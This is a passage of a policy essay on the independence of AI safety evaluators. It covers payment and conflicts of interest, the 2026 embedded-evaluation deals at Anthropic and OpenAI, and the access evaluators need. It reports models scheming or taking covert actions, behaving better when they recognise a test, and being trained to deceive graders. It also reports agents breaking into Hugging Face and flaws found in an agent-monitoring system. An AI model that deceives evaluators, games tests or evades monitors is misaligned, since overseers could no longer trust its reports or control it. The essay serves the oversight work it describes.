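The best test of changing who pays comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured emissions and sent reports to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe what happened when they and the regulator changed these terms.

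They took 473 plants, divided them at random into two groups and left one group under the old system. For the other group, over two years, they made a package of changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so that plants could no longer shop for a lenient one.
2. They paid auditors from a central fund.
3. They fixed the fee in advance, at a level above the usual market price.
4. They sent other technical staff to a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit to repeat the measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
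5. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports, using the back-checks to measure accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when 59 per cent actually did. Many reported readings fell just below the legal limit, which would be unlikely if auditors had measured honestly. Auditors under the new terms were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

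Because the plants were divided at random, the improvement can be attributed to the package as a whole. Some auditors also worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the new terms applied. Their skill and equipment were the same in both groups, so the terms of the work must explain the difference. But the experiment cannot show how much each term contributed. Central payment might have achieved little if nobody had repeated the measurements. The accuracy bonus started for the whole treated group at once, so any later improvement could also reflect experience.

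A developer or regulator that wanted these results would therefore be unwise to copy only the central fund. As the equivalent of a back-check, a second team could rerun a random sample of tests on the same checkpoint without seeing the first team's scores. This would work well for tests with definite answers, but less well for judgements about whether a risk is acceptable, since two honest teams might disagree and there is no measurement to settle the disagreement.

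### When bond issuers began to pay

Bond ratings offer a simpler comparison, because one rating agency changed who paid it while another did not. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's charged investors for its corporate bond ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's already did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after the switch.

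Standard & Poor's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid for them. After S&P began charging issuers instead, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where the agency had the most to gain from pleasing the issuer, either because the expected fees were higher or because the bond's quality was poor. A general change in the agency's standards would not explain that pattern as easily. The study does not establish that the later ratings were less accurate, since the earlier ones may have been too harsh. It isolates the effect of payment better than the Gujarat experiment can, though without random assignment.

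### Equity, bonuses and promotion inside AI companies

Internal evaluators depend on the developer more than any outside auditor does. The developer pays their salaries, and many employees of AI companies also hold equity in their employer. American auditors are not allowed to own shares in a client whose accounts they work on. The same rule at AI companies would bar much of the workforce from evaluating models.

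An evaluator who holds $2 million in company shares would lose $60,000 by recommending a delay that reduced the company's value by 3 per cent. Few people would consciously change a finding for that reason, but an evaluator might still ask to rerun a bad result and accept a good one the first time.

Equity can also encourage caution. If a dangerous launch could ruin the company, someone who cannot sell their shares for several years has a reason to prevent it. This incentive is strongest for disasters that people would discover and trace to the company. It is much weaker for harms that fall on the public without affecting the share price, such as a chatbot that slowly worsens some users' delusions.

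Paying evaluators entirely in cash would remove their direct stake, but if the cash were worth less than the equity, they would earn less than the people who build models, and some of the best researchers would choose to build models instead. A developer could avoid this by paying the full value in cash. It could also have evaluators who already own shares sell them on a schedule fixed in advance. Selling is difficult while a company is private, and evaluators could still hold stakes in rivals or suppliers. None of these measures would make an employee neutral, given that the forensic experts favored their side after merely being told which side they were on.

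If a manager rewards staff for shipping models, an evaluator who delays a launch does worse on bonuses and promotions than one who approves it. Bank regulators addressed this problem after the 2008 financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009) call for banks to set risk-control staff's pay independently of the business areas those staff oversee. An AI company could similarly have someone outside the training and product teams decide evaluators' bonuses and promotions, based on whether their predictions held up after launch and whether other teams could reproduce their results.

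People who work for outside evaluators may also hold equity in AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that outside evaluators recruit from AI companies, whose former staff often cannot sell their shares for some time. These recruits may also later want a job at a company they have evaluated. In an undated post in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes acknowledged that the rapid rise in pay at AI companies made recruiting harder for METR, the evaluator she founded. Evaluators who can earn much more by joining a developer have some reason to stay on good terms with it.

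Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. These would address the conflict of interest created by a possible job offer from the developer, but they would also shrink an already small pool of experts. Some of the people who understand frontier training best have only worked at developers, so a long waiting period could leave evaluators independent but poorly informed. A shorter ban on evaluating one's own former employer, combined with the sale of any shares, would exclude fewer experts.

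### Anthropic's contract with Accenture

Outside evaluators do not work for the developer, though some do business with it. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that staff from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside Anthropic. They would test models and safeguards and assess alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. Faculty, an AI business that Accenture had acquired, would lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

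Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. In December 2025, Anthropic had already announced a joint business group with Accenture to help companies adopt Claude and train about 30,000 Accenture staff on the model (Anthropic, 2025). Besides its evaluation fee, Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in Claude's success. A finding that Claude was unsafe could make it harder for Accenture's consultants to win customers.

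On the day Anthropic announced the contract, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), whose conditions the contract appears to fail. The document asks that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies, that AI companies not own or govern the evaluators, and that no payment depend on the findings. It also asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that the joint business group conflicts with the first condition.

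In addition to the Sarbanes-Oxley bans, the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission forbids an auditor to have a direct business relationship with an audit client, except as an ordinary customer. A joint group to promote the client's main product would probably not qualify for that exception. These rules do not apply to AI evaluation, but they show how unusual the arrangement would be in auditing, the profession with the longest experience of such conflicts.

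In its announcement, Anthropic says Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI is an advantage for the evaluation. It also says that the evaluators do not reduce its own responsibility for safety, and that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is important and urgent, but that the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traces that position to a policy framework Anthropic published in June, before the contract. The agreement is non-exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

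Accenture emphasises Faculty's experience of testing models for leading AI developers and its work for governments. Accenture's size may also protect its independence. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, the roughly $200 million a year would be about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. A small evaluator with one large customer would be much more exposed to pressure from that customer.

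Size did not protect Arthur Andersen, though. Enron's $52 million was less than 1 per cent of the firm's worldwide revenue, but it mattered far more to the partners who ran the account. The equivalent question for Accenture is how the leaders of Faculty and of the Anthropic business group earn their bonuses. Accenture could answer part of the criticism by separating the two groups' management and pay, and publishing the terms.

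A few days before the 2025 deal, Accenture had also announced a similar partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor (Constellation Research, *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale*, 2025). This makes Accenture less dependent on Claude in particular, but it also gives the firm a reason to want businesses to keep buying AI from both companies. A general warning about frontier models would hurt sales of either.

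The conflict also arises outside large consultancies. The 2025 post *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* raises the same concern about firms that rank models using private test questions while doing business with the models' developers. Keeping the questions private makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a paying customer got a generous score.

### Evaluators who take no fee

METR has gone furthest in refusing developers' money. It relies mainly on donations, accepts no funding from AI companies, and declines donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. This is stricter than the policy Barnes described in her post, when METR was open to gifts from some employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. She wrote then that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

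CNBC (2026) reported that METR took no payment for its review of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR also evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 without pay. In September, Anthropic said it was in talks with METR about a METR-funded pilot of parts of embedded evaluation. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, hardware and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

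Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, agreed to a six-week pilot with OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither the organisation nor its staff accept payment. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. It must also approve each team member, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but a developer that can reject individual evaluators has some of the power that Gujarat's plants lost when they could no longer choose their auditors.

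Free computing is a smaller problem than a fee, partly because only the developer can supply access to an unreleased model, but it still makes the evaluator dependent on the developer. METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens" (the units in which developers measure and charge for model use) for general research as well as for evaluations. A developer annoyed by a report could withdraw that support without breaking any contract for the evaluation itself. Long-term commitments of computing credit that the developer could not cancel after a bad finding would reduce this risk.

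Even when an evaluator refuses payment, the developer still decides whether the evaluation happens. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers control the terms whether they pay an evaluator or only invite one. Payment creates a conflict of interest. Invitation avoids that conflict, but companies have little incentive to invite anyone and can still restrict what the evaluator reports. An unpaid evaluator who wants to be invited back may hesitate to reach a harsh conclusion, much as a paid one would.

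Donors have their own interests and beliefs. The Straits Times reported that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the organisations behind the open letter grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in existential risk, and that people move between these organisations, their funders and AI companies. One of his examples is a METR board member who had also been a founding adviser at Transluce.

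These ties matter less than a salary because a donor who fears catastrophe gains nothing from a favourable report on Claude. The money is therefore unlikely to make METR lenient about the risks its donors care about. It is more likely to affect what evaluators look for. Organisations with similar donors may put most of their effort into loss of control and little into, say, errors in medical advice. They may also trust a developer whose staff share their worldview. A developer that used several evaluators with different sources of funding would be less exposed to either bias, and the letter's signatories ask for more than one evaluator and for differing viewpoints. Some signatories work for METR or Transluce, which have their own reasons to prefer non-profit evaluators to a consultancy.

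Brundage and colleagues would make disclosure of financial relationships mandatory. Readers could then judge cases like these for themselves, but research on conflicts of interest suggests that disclosure alone is a weak remedy. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help other people guess the value of coins in a jar. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate.

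METR announced in August 2026 that donors had committed about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, CNBC reported. But METR still had fewer than 50 full-time staff, and donors can change their priorities. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model and need to know whether they would lose their business after an unfavourable report.

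### Pooled funds

Under a pooled fund, developers would pay for evaluations without choosing their own evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie proposed one in July 2025. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set the qualifications for evaluators, and select and pay them. Evaluators who worked with a single company would have to rotate after a set period.

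At the upper end, a company would contribute $50 million a year if its capital spending stayed at that level. Anthropic's expected $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, so it apparently accepts that evaluation is worth considerably more than the proposal would have raised from any one company. Getting competitors to give up control of the money together is the difficulty. A contributor could leave a voluntary fund after a critical report, which would affect every evaluator the fund supported. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money. The Forum could do so quickly, but the fund would need directors whom the Forum's members could not remove.

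Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom and helped to draft legislation on licensed evaluators, told CNBC that without government oversight such evaluators might start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep AI companies' business. Government funding would remove this financial dependence on developers but make evaluators depend on ministers instead. The United Kingdom already pays for evaluation through its AI Security Institute, whose staff do not need contracts from the developers they assess. However, the institute relies on ministers to keep funding it, and they may also want AI companies to invest in the country. A compulsory levy on developers, paid to a body with its own board, would give evaluators some protection from pressure by both developers and ministers.

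The Gujarat experiment suggests that the proposed pooled fund should also assign evaluators by lottery, pay them a fixed fee whatever they find, and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the lottery would include only evaluators with the right expertise and security clearance and no financial tie to the developer. So few organisations qualify that some lotteries would have only one or two entrants. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities.

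Until more evaluators exist, a fund could assign individual specialists instead of whole organisations, and train new specialists by having them rerun completed tests. These reruns could begin before anyone settles the funding dispute. Accenture and METR both have staff inside Anthropic, and each could rerun a random sample of the other's tests.

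## What evaluators need to see

Two evaluators can rerun each other's tests only if the developer gives both the same material. Even an evaluator with a secure budget and a boss who has no stake in the launch may depend on the training team for evidence. If the team supplies only the finished model and a summary of thirty internal tests, the evaluator can repeat those tests and confirm the scores. It cannot tell whether the team ran forty tests and left out the ten worst results, or trained the model on questions much like those in the summary. The evaluator's report could be entirely accurate even though the training team decided most of what went into it.

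### How drug reviewers check a company's own trials

American drug regulators have long judged products from tests that the manufacturer ran. Drug companies design, pay for and run the trials of their own drugs, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the results justify approval. The agency rarely repeats a trial, which could take years and expose more patients to an unproven drug. Instead, it examines the company's work at several points:

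- Before a major trial begins, the company can ask the FDA to agree in writing to the design, the statistical analysis and the endpoints, which are the outcomes that will count as success. This makes it hard to switch later to whichever outcome looks best.
- The company's application includes data on individual patients as well as averages.
- FDA statisticians rerun the main analyses and try others, for example by changing how they count patients who dropped out.
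- Inspectors visit some of the clinics that took part and compare patients' records with the data the company submitted.

Research on antidepressants shows how much difference this access makes. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with what medical journals published about them. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that made the drug look effective. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51 per cent. Someone who reads only a developer's system card is in much the same position.

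Inspections can catch data that were false from the start. In a trial of the antibiotic Ketek with about 24,000 patients, FDA inspectors visited the doctor who had enrolled the most and found serious problems with her records. She later went to prison for fraud. But David Ross, who had reviewed the drug's safety for the FDA, wrote in *The FDA and the Case of Ketek* (2007) that managers presented the trial to the agency's outside advisers without mentioning the doubts about its data.

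An AI developer could give its internal evaluators similar access without waiting for a law. Before post-training ends, the evaluators and the training team could write down which measures will decide the launch and which scores would count against it. Doing this for the GPT-4o update would have required the two teams to discuss whether users' approval was a sensible measure.

Full transcripts of the model's answers are the equivalent of patient-level data in a clinical trial. A 98 per cent pass rate on a safety test can look fine even if most of the failures involve suicidal users, which evaluators would discover by reading the transcripts. They can also use the transcripts to rescore the answers by their own method. An inspection would mean looking at the training records and talking to the engineers.

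The comparison with drug approval is limited because a developer may change its model several times a year, while an approved drug remains the same molecule. Unlike a tumour in a drug trial, a model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which is a reason for AI evaluators to see more than the final test results.

### What each kind of access lets an evaluator check

Researchers had begun classifying types of access to AI models well before the disputes of 2026. *Structured Access for Third Party Research*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, matched forms of access to the research that needed them, up to the ability to modify a model's parameters. Apollo Research's post *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses two simpler categories: black-box access, which lets evaluators study only a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box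 access, which lets them look inside the model to find out why it behaved as it did. The joint paper behind that post adds a third category for information about how the developer built and tested the model.

In practice, an evaluator might ask for eight things:

| Access | What the evaluator can check | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the final version | How the model responds to the evaluator's own tests | Behaviour that the model shows only when it doesn't suspect a test |
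| A version without safeguards | What the model can do if someone gets past its safeguards | How well the safeguards work |
| Reasoning traces | Whether the model noticed the test, and the reasons it gave itself for acting | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down |
| Earlier checkpoints | When a behaviour appeared or disappeared | What caused the change |
| Training data and reward records | Whether training rewarded the behaviour | Why engineers chose the data and rewards |
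| Internal test results | Whether the developer's summary is a fair selection | Problems that nobody tested for |
| Staff interviews | What worried the people who built the model | What staff have forgotten or are afraid to mention |
| Internal messages | What staff thought before anyone asked them | Conversations held elsewhere |

Querying the final version of a model is the least intrusive form of access, but evaluators learn less from it if the model recognises tests. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI tested models for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate in a version of its o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent after special training. An evaluator who saw only the answers might have reported a thirtyfold improvement without investigating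 further. OpenAI cautioned that the models' growing ability to recognise an evaluation might have affected the result, and that the findings relied on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning.

Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, can help evaluators judge whether a model is aware of being tested, but they are not conclusive. When Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16 per cent of samples, down from 43 per cent for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Forkast reported Apollo's warning that the new model might be less aware of being tested, or might only be showing it less. To find out which explanation is right, evaluators have to look at how training changed the model.

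Testing a model without its safeguards shows what the model itself can do. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol's ability to carry out cyberattacks, it switched off the classifiers that normally block such requests, according to OpenAI's account of the evaluation. With the classifiers on, a low score could mean either that the model lacked the skill or that the classifiers blocked the requests. A developer needs to know which, because classifiers can fail after launch.

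Earlier checkpoints matter most if a model can learn to hide a fault. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes this argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The final version of a scheming model would escape detection only if it judged well when to scheme and evaluators could not understand its reasoning. It may not have had both advantages earlier in training, so an earlier checkpoint might reveal the scheming. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this but thinks it likely. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in persuading developers to allow them.

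Some developers already share early versions of their models. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its description of its external testing. Comparing versions can show that a behaviour changed, but evaluators need training records to find out why.

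TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. A model may do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down because its developer trained it to do well on that test. The score would then be weak evidence of how the model would react to a shutdown in other circumstances. Evaluators need the training data and evaluation logs to find out whether this happened.

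Training records also help evaluators tell a local mistake from a general one. Engineers can remove a few bad examples that taught a model to deceive its graders, but the problem is much harder to fix if hundreds of training tasks each rewarded a little deception. Apollo Research worries that teams under pressure will tend to conclude they have the easier problem.

Even complete training data leave out the decisions engineers made during training. Suppose they notice alarming thoughts in a model's reasoning and add examples of more acceptable reasoning to the training data. Each correction may be sensible, but after enough rounds they may have trained the model to make its reasoning look acceptable whatever it intends to do. Apollo therefore proposes that developers log what staff noticed during training and how they responded, and show the log to evaluators. The log would reveal fewer trade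 secrets than the data. However, nobody yet knows how many such corrections are too many.

Interviews and internal messages can reveal doubts that staff never formally tested. An evaluator with access to the Slack channel where OpenAI staff reportedly discussed sycophancy could have judged, before the GPT-4o launch, how clear the warnings were. Messages are also less likely than interviews to reflect what staff decided to say after something went wrong.

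*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives two further reasons to look beyond the final model. A model can cause harm while staff are using it inside the company, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Querying the finished model would not show that a monitor was switched off for part of the company.

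In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues instead grade audits by how much confidence they justify. The lowest of their AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1, is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The highest level, AAL-4, is continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. AAL-3 and AAL-4 will need technical work before auditors can use them widely.

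The scale is useful because auditors who use it must state how much a conclusion depends on trusting the developer. A company's own evaluators could do the same by marking each finding in a launch report as something they tested themselves, confirmed from records, or heard from the training team.

### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to control the pace of AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic pledged to give evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The promises followed news that summer that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

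Employees at a large AI company have different levels of access, and many cannot see the training data or the most sensitive models. But an ordinary employee can usually search the company's chat system, ask a colleague an unplanned question and hear about a problem over lunch. These informal sources are among the most useful to an evaluator, but they are the hardest to write into a contract.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published at the end of that month, warned that the plan might not amount to much if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight in decisions. The following day, in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it listed four claims that a developer should be able to support with evidence:

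1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' controls.
2. Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
4. If the model reasoned about doing so, the developer would detect it.

Checking all four would require most of the eight kinds of access. Checking the first requires training data and reward records, and checking the third requires records of how staff and automated systems have used the model. An evaluator with only the finished model could make progress on the second.

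METR's access at Anthropic is measured against that of the company's own risk assessors. This is a more useful standard than "employee-like" access because the risk assessors' work most resembles an outside evaluator's, but it still depends on how much Anthropic shows its risk assessors.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. It said they would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each organisation had a different task:

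| Assessor | Task | What it can see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, reasoning traces, rewards and flagged behaviour | Six staff for four months; interviews only with authorised employees |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Sampled checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records | The first phase covers one training run, OpenAI's largest |
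| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, reasoning traces, many past transcripts, selected internal tests and safety documents | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings during training | The internals of models in training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

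These terms give evaluators much more than the ability to query a finished model. Apollo can see how training rewarded particular outputs, and METR can set its own priorities within the run it examines. The Transluce pilot would be useful even if it found no dangerous behaviour, because it covers the tests that OpenAI's internal evaluators rely on. If those tests are weak, giving the internal evaluators more authority would not help much.

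But they are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce described its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It called the pilot a first step and expects a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI tied the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thought the company appeared to be retreating from the pledge.

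Much of the criticism concerns whom evaluators can talk to. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI selects the employees who may speak to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, OpenAI has to be involved before they have a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer with an awkward concern would therefore have to tell the company about it before discussing it in detail, which will deter some people even if OpenAI does not intend to punish them.

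Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none had access to internal Slack. She said interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators before the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak knows these arrangements from the inside, but he was also in dispute with the company.

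OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and ask the company for formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the access was deep and covered the tools and models most important for the claims under assessment.

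That is a reasonable defence of a first pilot with a narrow question. A team studying one training run may learn more from its reward records than from a year of unrelated Slack messages. But choosing a narrow scope means assuming that OpenAI and its assessors already know where the problems are. Informal conversations are most likely to uncover the problems that nobody expected.

In early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed publicly about how much the pilot covered. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (Elbadil, 2026), one of OpenAI's technical staff said that this part was the full training run of the company's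 next frontier model. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

Both sides may be describing the same access. The next frontier model's training run could be the most important thing for an outsider to examine at OpenAI and still not be enough for Apollo's purpose. Records of that run mainly help show whether training rewarded subversion, and provide much less evidence of how other models have behaved while OpenAI's staff were using them.

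The agreement left room for this dispute. It limited access to agreed claims, specific models and set periods, and it let OpenAI withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it was unfavourable. An evaluator who hasn't seen the material cannot easily judge which reason applies. A better agreement would list the models, training runs and records by name before work began. It would also send disputes to someone outside the research organisation, as the Transluce agreement does by allowing appeals to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

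### What METR and Redwood found in three weeks

OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement that summer. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and supplied devices that never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

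The two researchers found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary.

In three weeks, two visitors who had never worked at OpenAI found faults that its own staff had apparently missed. The faults were in the code and the way the system worked, so an evaluator who could only query the finished model would have had little chance of finding them. OpenAI considered the faults real enough to fix, which makes this better evidence for access than most of the arguments on either side.

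The pilot is weaker evidence for independence. METR and Redwood specialise in this kind of problem, and a skilled internal team with three uninterrupted weeks might have found the same things. The pilot had no comparison group. OpenAI was also expanding the monitoring system at the time and might have found some of the faults itself.

In an earlier case, a government evaluator, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. This helped its team understand the design before attacking the released version. CAISI found two security flaws and at first thought attackers could not exploit them, but further work showed that they could. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the result as a real improvement in security. A team that had seen less of the design, or had stopped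 sooner, might have reported the flaws as harmless.

OpenAI has acknowledged a similar limit in the AI agents it uses to search for bad behaviour in its models. It said in December that what the agents find depends on their access and resources, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026). An evaluator's report should therefore describe what the evaluator could see, since "we found no problem" means little without that information.

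### The price of access

The most obvious drawback of giving evaluators access is the risk to trade secrets. AI companies worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. The risk is real because the same few organisations work for several competing developers. Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit into a sentence or two, such as a new training method. A developer can protect the first kind by keeping the data on its own machines and limiting how much anyone can copy. For the second kind, which an evaluator can remember, it has to rely on confidentiality agreements.

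Developers can reduce the risk by sharing limited material first. Apollo suggests an old training run whose secrets have lost most of their value, or only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. An evaluator could also send the developer instructions for an automated search of the training data and receive only the scores. That protects the data well but makes it hard to investigate anything unexpected. Financial auditors, chip manufacturers and security firms already handle secrets from competing clients, so the problem isn't unique to AI.

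Running tests on the developer's computers can protect the developer, but it may also let the developer read the evaluator's questions and later train a model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need protection and explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to provide it. Until such methods are practical, evaluators could keep a reserve of questions and use each one only once.

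Access also creates security risks. A model without safeguards is more dangerous if someone steals or misuses it, and realistic tests can go wrong. In the AI Security Institute's cyber evaluation, the agents had live internet access to better match the conditions of a human attacker, but they had permission to attack only simulated networks. OpenAI's account of what went wrong lists 19 events, two of which involved its own model. Outside evaluators who want this kind of access need security as good as the developer's, which is expensive for a small non-profit.

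Helping outside evaluators takes less staff time than developers might fear. If each of Apollo's six evaluators needed two hours a week from OpenAI's engineers, they would use about 200 hours over four months. That is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, but many of those hours would come from the few people who understand the training run and are busiest before a launch. Apollo also doubts that developers will get much help with debugging in return, since their own engineers know the systems better. Outsiders can, however, examine a training run while it is still in progress, which need not delay the launch.

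The last drawback is that evaluators can grow too close to the developer. Those who spend months in its offices get to know the people they are judging, pick up the company's way of describing its problems and rely on its staff for favours. Bank supervisors have had this problem. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks before the financial crisis, and his report criticised its supervisors for deferring too much to the banks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants, limits how long they can stay at one site.

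Of OpenAI's four assessors, Goodfire is probably the most exposed to OpenAI's influence. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz noted a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour, but Mowshowitz still thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it would be a mistake to count it as an independent check on whether they are safe.

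Internal evaluators are closer to the training team than external evaluators are, but giving them access is much easier and less risky for the developer, because trade secrets stay inside the company and nobody has to escort them. A developer could let its evaluators read checkpoints, reward records, test results and the training team's technical channels by default, with someone outside the training team deciding on any exceptions. Fear of leaks to rivals is a weak reason to refuse internal evaluators this access.

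A developer could divide the work among outside evaluators instead of rotating them to limit their closeness to the training team. Some evaluators could gather evidence inside the company, while colleagues who have never met the training team read it and write the conclusion. Those colleagues would need to see the same confidential material, so the developer would have to trust a few more people with it.

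## Who can stop a launch

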